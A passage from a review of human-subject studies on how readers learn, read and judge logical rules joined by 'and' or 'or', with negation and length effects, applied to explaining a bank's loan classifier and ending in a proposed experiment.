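| adult and stretched | 13.8 | 8.9 |

When the label was meaningless, people took longer to learn the rule with "or", as in earlier studies. In the inflation task, people learned it faster than the rule about small yellow balloons. Almost all the participants whom Pazzani and Schulenburg questioned said that adults inflate balloons more easily, that stretching helps, and that colour and dipping make no difference. Only the rule with "or" matched these beliefs.

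The first two rules use different features, so the reversal can't be attributed to the connective alone. The third rule allows a closer comparison, though across two experiments. With the same two features, the "or" rule took 17 more trials to learn than the "and" rule in the "alpha" task, but only half a trial more in the inflation task.

Pazzani's computer model offers a possible explanation for this. Without relevant knowledge, the program starts with a conjunction of everything it sees in the first positive example and drops features as it makes mistakes, which works well for concepts defined by "and". With knowledge, it starts from one known cause. If a later positive example shows a different known cause, the program joins the two with "or". In simulations of the first experiment, the model reproduced the reversal.

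Loan applicants have ideas about why income, arrears and guarantors matter, as people do about stretching a balloon but not about the colour of a square. The large gaps found with meaningless labels therefore probably overstate how hard "or" is for them. Such knowledge may help less when a classifier relies on something unexpected. "Small and yellow" took 11 more trials to learn in the inflation task than in the "alpha" task, although this difference fell just short of significance.

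### Discovering a rule and being told it

The participants in these experiments had to infer a hidden rule, whereas the reader of an explanation is told the rule. Much of the trouble with "or" comes from having to find the rule. People pick the wrong cards, look for a shared feature that doesn't exist, or start from an example that reveals only half of the rule. None of this affects someone who reads "red or square" and has to decide whether a blue square qualifies.

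The gap also seems to shrink when the experimenter tells people more about the rule. Pazzani's students had to find both the features and the connective, and in the "alpha" task they needed 13 to 17 more trials to learn "or" than "and". Salatas and Bourne's students, who already knew the features, needed two more. These studies differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. Experiments in which people read the complete rule are a more direct test.

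The learning experiments apply to people who see only explanations of single decisions. Under the loan rule, one successful applicant gets the explanation "steady income and no arrears" and another gets "a guarantor and a deposit". A loan officer who wants to learn the bank's policy from many such explanations has to infer a disjunctive rule whose cases may have nothing in common. If the bank omits "or" to simplify its explanations, it makes the policy harder for this officer to work out.

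## Experiments on reading and judging stated rules

In experiments that give people the complete rule, the choice between "and" and "or" makes little difference. Negation, length and unfamiliar concepts slow people down more.

### "And" compared with "or"

Booth, Muise and Shah (2019), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of the Knowledge Compilation Map*, tested Darwiche and Marquis's view that some logical languages are unsuitable for people to read. They wrote programs that make decisions in three settings: driving on a highway, deciding how urgently casualties need treatment, and playing the hand game chopsticks. For each action, they produced a DNF summarising when the program takes it. They then translated each DNF into seven other versions, including a CNF, a decision diagram and a d-DNNF.

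Participants saw a situation and a rule, and decided whether the program would take the action. The rules appeared as indented lists, with "all of" for "and" and "one or more of" for "or". Some of the programs were designed to behave badly, such as one that merges a car left when another vehicle is already there, so that participants couldn't rely on common sense.

The 25 participants answered 60 questions each in about an hour. On average, they got 92.6% right, took 32.5 seconds per question and rated their confidence at 4.56 out of 5. The table shows p-values, which are the probabilities of an effect at least as large as the observed one if the property made no difference.

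| Property | Accuracy | Time | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting (driving, casualties or game) | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| Size of the formula | 0.95 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| "Not" applied to whole groups of conditions | 0.046 | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| "Or" of conjunctions (DNF) | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.47 |
| "And" of disjunctions (CNF) | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Alternatives never hold together (deterministic) | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
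| Parts of an "and" share no features (decomposable) | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.040 |
| Every "or" is a question about one feature | 0.35 | 0.025 | 0.40 |

Booth and colleagues had expected DNFs to be the easiest to read, but found no sign of it on any measure. The setting mattered most, and Chopsticks was the hardest. Some participants blamed the arithmetic it required, so checking each condition can add more difficulty than the logic that joins them. The three p-values between 0.025 and 0.046 are weak evidence, because about one of 24 tests would give a p-value below 0.05 by chance.

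Answer times varied so widely (the standard deviation was 27.8 seconds) that this study could easily have missed a difference of two or three seconds. The analysis also treats size separately, so the result applies to formulas of equal size. A translation that makes a formula much longer would still slow readers down. DNFs and CNFs both mix "and" with "or", so the comparison tests how to nest the connectives more than which one is easier.

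Baron, Granot and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Logical Expressions with Negations*, compared "and" with "or" by asking 205 professional software developers what short Python programs would print. Each program set three variables, such as "is_green", to true or false and then tested a condition that joined all three with either "and" or "or". The conditions negated between zero and three of the variables.

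The developers almost always answered correctly, mostly within 10 to 20 seconds, so the connectives are compared by response time. They were slightly faster with "and" than with "or" (p = 0.001). The difference came entirely from true conditions (p = 0.0004), with no reliable difference when the condition was false (p = 0.33).

Baron and colleagues attribute this pattern to the design of their experiment. An "and" is false if any part is false, and an "or" is true if any part is true. To make developers read every condition to the end, they chose values so that only the third part decided the outcome.

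| Condition | Values of its three parts |
|---|---|
| "And", true | true, true, true |
| "And", false | true, true, false |
| "Or", true | false, false, true |
| "Or", false | false, false, false |

The "and" conditions had 2.5 true parts on average, and the "or" conditions had 0.5. Baron and colleagues suggest that people process true parts faster than false ones, and uniform values faster than mixed ones. The true "and" conditions had both advantages, while the true "or" conditions had mixed values, most of them false. If they are right, the small advantage of "and" comes from the values of the parts and not from the connective. But they thought of this explanation after seeing the results, so it still needs to be tested in a new experiment.

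The design also removed an advantage that "or" often has in practice. A reader checking "steady income or guarantor" can stop as soon as they see that the applicant has a steady income. Many participants in Booth and colleagues' study said that DNFs let them stop early. A reader checking an "and" can also stop once they find a false part, so which connective is quicker to check depends partly on how often the condition holds.

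In a third comparison, a pilot study for *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) varied the numbers of conjunctions and disjunctions in sets of rules and found no significant difference between their effects. Longer recommendations took more time to read, whether conjunctions or disjunctions had lengthened them. The researchers therefore ignored the distinction in their main experiment. They give no figures for the pilot, so readers cannot tell how large a difference it could have missed.

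### Negation

In the Python experiment, negation had a clearer effect than the connective. Participants took longer with one negated variable than with none, and longer still with two (p < 0.001 for both). A third negation made no reliable difference (p = 0.08), perhaps because a condition that negates every variable is uniform and so easier to read.

The developers also read seven conditions about two variables, most of them in equivalent pairs. By De Morgan's laws, "not (p and q)" means the same as "not p or not q", and "not (p or q)" the same as "not p and not q", so each of these two pairs has one version with "and" and one with "or". Neither pair showed a reliable difference in time (p-values of 0.59 and 0.07).

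Double negations were the hardest, and only they produced more than a few mistakes. Even among them, the number of negations did not determine the difficulty. The developers needed less time for "not not p or not not q", which has four negations, than for the equivalent "not (not p and not q)", which has three.

The fastest of the seven conditions was a plain "p and q" that was false, so the program printed what came after "else". It took much less time than "not (p and q)", which expresses the same logic. This suggests that the bank could present its loan rule by describing the approvals and adding that it refuses everyone else. Describing the approvals takes two conjunctions without negation, whereas describing the refusals takes four conjunctions of negated features. Developers read "else" every day, though, and other readers may find it less natural.

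Participants in Booth and colleagues' study also had trouble with negated groups of conditions. Of the 25 participants, 23 named "none of" as particularly hard, and only one mentioned "not both of". The researchers had expected "none of" to be easy because English has the word "nor".

In an explanation of a refused loan, rewording "not b and not c" as "has arrears and lacks a guarantor" may therefore help readers more than changing the connective.

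### Length and new concepts

Booth and colleagues planned to test two more forms, but people in the pilot studies were unwilling to engage with such long formulas. One of these forms is the complete list of inputs that Calautti and colleagues base their warning about exponential size on. The pilot studies support their view that readers reject such a list. But participants in the main study read shorter DNFs for the same kinds of decisions and had no more trouble with them than with the other forms.

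Lage and colleagues measured which kinds of length cost the most time. Their rules described the food preferences or medical treatment of imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Each line of a rule set gave a condition and the foods or drugs to recommend when it held. Both the conditions and the recommendations could contain "and" and "or". Participants did three tasks:

- predict a recommendation from the rules
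- check whether a given recommendation fitted them
- work out whether changing one fact about the alien would change the answer

The researchers recruited 900 people online and analysed the 367 who passed the practice questions and didn't take unusually long over any question. An earlier version of the study, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018), used only the second task and analysed 452 people. The table gives the estimated change in answer time, in seconds, for the recipe and medical versions of each study.

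| Change to the rules | Narayanan and colleagues (recipes / medicine) | Lage and colleagues (recipes / medicine) |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +3.8 / +3.3 | +1.0 / +1.2 |
| One more item in each recommendation | +1.3 / +1.7 | +1.6 / +2.4 |
| One more new concept | +8.4 / +4.6 | +5.9 / +6.0 |
| Writing concepts out in full instead of defining them on separate lines | −15.3 / −11.8 | −7.9 / −13.0 |
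| One more repetition of the conditions | +2.4 / +2.1 | +0.9 / +1.9 |

In the later study, repetition had no statistically reliable effect, and extra lines and extra items had reliable effects in only one of the two versions. The studies' results also differ on whether an extra line adds more difficulty than an extra item.

Both studies tested rules that define new concepts. For example, a rule set might define "windy" as "coughing or checking the news" and then use "windy" in later lines. The researchers expected such definitions to save time, but participants in both studies were faster when the rules spelled out the full condition each time. Names such as "passed screening" can make a formula much shorter, but these results suggest that having to learn a name first slows readers down. A name they already know may work better, but neither study tested this.

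No rule set had more than ten lines, not counting definitions. If each line beyond that added the same amount of time, a DNF with 27 conjunctions would take between 25 and 95 seconds longer to use than one with two. That would be tedious but manageable for an auditor, and probably too long for an applicant who wants a quick answer.

Complexity mostly affected how long people took, with little effect on accuracy, perhaps because the instructions put accuracy first. The task affected both. In the later study, people took 9 to 21 seconds longer to work out the effect of a change than to predict a recommendation, and they made more mistakes. Rejected loan applicants face much the same task when they want to know what change would get them approved.

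### Longer conjunctions and the meaning of "and"

Researchers who prefer short conjunctions also assume that readers want them. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019) tested this assumption in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, using rules that learning programs had found in four data sets. Online workers saw pairs of rules, usually a short conjunction and a longer one that held for a similar number of cases. In one pair, the first rule classified a mushroom as edible based on four properties and the second based on its odour alone. The workers said which rule seemed more plausible and how strongly they preferred it.

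The workers made 1,002 judgments on 158 pairs of rules. They tended to prefer the longer rule in the data sets on mushrooms (a rank correlation of 0.37 between length and preference) and quality of life in cities (0.20). Length made no reliable difference in the data sets on films and traffic accidents.

Fürnkranz and colleagues suggest that a longer rule can give a fuller picture. "It has a trunk" is enough to identify an elephant, but it leaves out that elephants are heavy, large and grey, with tusks and big ears. The longer description is a necessary condition, since it lists what elephants have in common. This is an argument for the strongest necessary conditions that Calautti and colleagues compute. But the experiment doesn't test that argument directly, because all its rules had the form "if these conditions hold, then the mushroom is edible", which states a sufficient condition.

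Misreading "and" may explain some of the preference for longer rules. If a host invites "friends and colleagues" to a party, the guests include friends who are not colleagues. The phrase means the union of the two groups, which a logician would write with "or". Someone who reads a rule this way would think that each added condition makes it cover more cases, when it actually covers fewer.

To test this, Fürnkranz and colleagues repeated the experiment with extra questions in the entry quiz and compared the results for the two data sets in which workers had preferred longer rules. In each extra question, one of the two rules contained conditions that exclude each other, so nothing could satisfy it. To pass, workers had to prefer the other rule.

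| Data set | Failed the quiz, before / after the extra questions | Correlation between length and preference, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 11% / 31% | 0.20 / −0.03 |
| Mushrooms | 13% / 44% | 0.37 / 0.28 |

Among workers who passed the harder quiz, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities and shrank for mushrooms. Misreading "and" may explain part of the preference, but the quiz probably also selected more careful workers. Some who failed may have understood "and" but overlooked the contradiction.

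Still, the failure rates are concerning, because the rules explicitly required all the conditions to hold "simultaneously". If a bank writes "we approve applicants with a steady income and applicants with no arrears", readers may think that either condition is enough, when the loan rule requires both. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that "and" is clearer between whole statements, as in "the applicant has a steady income and the applicant has no arrears". The wording "all of the following" should also help.

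In another experiment in the same series, the workers saw how many films each rule applied to and what percentage of those films it classified correctly. Plausibility rose with the percentage (a correlation of 0.24), but the number of films had no reliable effect. Readers may therefore fail to notice that a conjunction such as "steady income and no arrears" leaves some approvals unexplained.

Plausibility also differs from comprehensibility. Fürnkranz and colleagues define one rule as more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when applying it, but their experiments did not measure these mistakes.

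### Rules, tables and weights

Layout may matter as much as logical form. Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, had people solve problems with decision tables, binary decision trees and two kinds of rules. According to Booth and colleagues, the 51 participants were non-experts who evaluated credit applications. They were significantly more accurate, faster and more confident with the tables, and also preferred them.

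The decision table, the best format in this study, lists combinations of conditions with the outcome for each. The combinations that lead to approval form a DNF, with the alternatives shown side by side. The result suggests that a good layout can make alternatives manageable, but it does not show that "or" is easy, because the formats differed in much more than their connectives.

Recent studies mostly compare rules with other kinds of explanation. In *Rules or Weights?* (2026), people predicted a classifier's output for mushrooms and wines. Some had rules as explanations, and others had weights showing how much each feature counts.

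People with rules got 78.7% of the mushrooms right while they could see the explanation and 63.9% when they could not. For wines, the figures were 74.8% and 63.9%. The paper concludes that rules are harder to recall than to read. People who had worked with weights got 72.3% of the wines right with no explanation in view, more than those who had worked with rules. A loan officer who has to remember the policy may therefore need a different kind of explanation from an applicant who can reread a letter.

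People's ratings of explanations do not reliably show which ones help them. *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) compared rules, feature importance scores and counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have led to a different prediction. Participants rated the rules easiest to understand and most satisfying. They rated the counterfactuals lower, even though these improved their performance on the task.

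*The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (2026) tested ways of leaving irrelevant detail out of logical explanations and found that the choice of method affected both accuracy and answer time. People were more accurate on positive cases (82%) than on negative ones (70%), which the paper links to older findings about conjunctive concepts. An experiment that tests conjunctions mainly on cases that satisfy them could therefore overstate how easy they are to judge.

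### The missing experiment

None of these studies compares a long conjunction with an equally long disjunction as explanations of a real classifier.

| Study | What people read | Why it leaves the comparison open |
|---|---|---|
| Booth and colleagues | Rules for simulated decisions | Almost every form mixes "and" with "or" |
| Baron and colleagues | Conditions with two or three variables | Short conditions, with more true parts under "and" |
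| Lage and colleagues | Invented rules about aliens | Only the pilot compared the connectives, without published figures |
| Fürnkranz and colleagues | Conjunctions learned from data | No disjunctions, and no test of applying the rules |
| Huysmans and colleagues | Tables, trees and rules | Compares formats instead of connectives |

Conjunctions and disjunctions can be compared fairly because a sufficient condition for one class can be restated as a necessary condition for the other. The restatement changes "and" to "or", or vice versa, but keeps the same features and length. If both values of every feature have names, neither version needs the word "not". The table shows two facts that might be true of a bank's classifier, each worded both ways.

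| Fact | With "and" | With "or" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The bank refuses anyone who has an irregular income and arrears. | Everyone the bank approves has a steady income or a clean record. |
| 2 | Everyone the bank refuses has an irregular income and arrears. | The bank approves anyone who has a steady income or a clean record. |

For the first fact, the "and" version gives a sufficient condition and the "or" version gives a necessary one. For the second fact, this is reversed. Testing both facts therefore separates the effect of the connective from the effect of whether the condition is sufficient or necessary.

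The researchers would train classifiers on real loan records and look for facts of both kinds with two, four and eight features. The second kind may be rare because it requires features that each guarantee approval on their own, so the two kinds might have to come from different classifiers. Each participant would see only one wording of any given fact.

Participants would then read about individual applicants and answer "approved", "refused" or "cannot tell". Some mistakes would show how they had read the rule. Given the first sentence in the table, someone who reads "and" as a union would answer "refused" for an applicant with an irregular income and a clean record, when the right answer is "cannot tell". Participants would also name a change that could alter a decision, and later apply the rule from memory.

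The researchers can remove the imbalance in the Python experiment by choosing which applicants to include. An applicant who makes three of four parts true in the "and" version makes one of four true in the "or" version. If applicants with one matching feature are as common as those with three, and those with none are as common as those with four, both versions have the same number of true parts on average. The researchers would also vary the position of the part that settles the answer, to measure how much readers gain by stopping early.

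If answer times varied as much as in Booth and colleagues' study, such an experiment would need about 1,350 answers for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-second difference. Comparing each person's times with their own average would reduce that number.

If conjunctions are easier to read, readers should do better with the "and" versions for both facts, and the advantage should probably grow as the rules get longer. If they do better with "and" for the first fact and "or" for the second, they find sufficient conditions easier than necessary ones, whichever connective the conditions contain.
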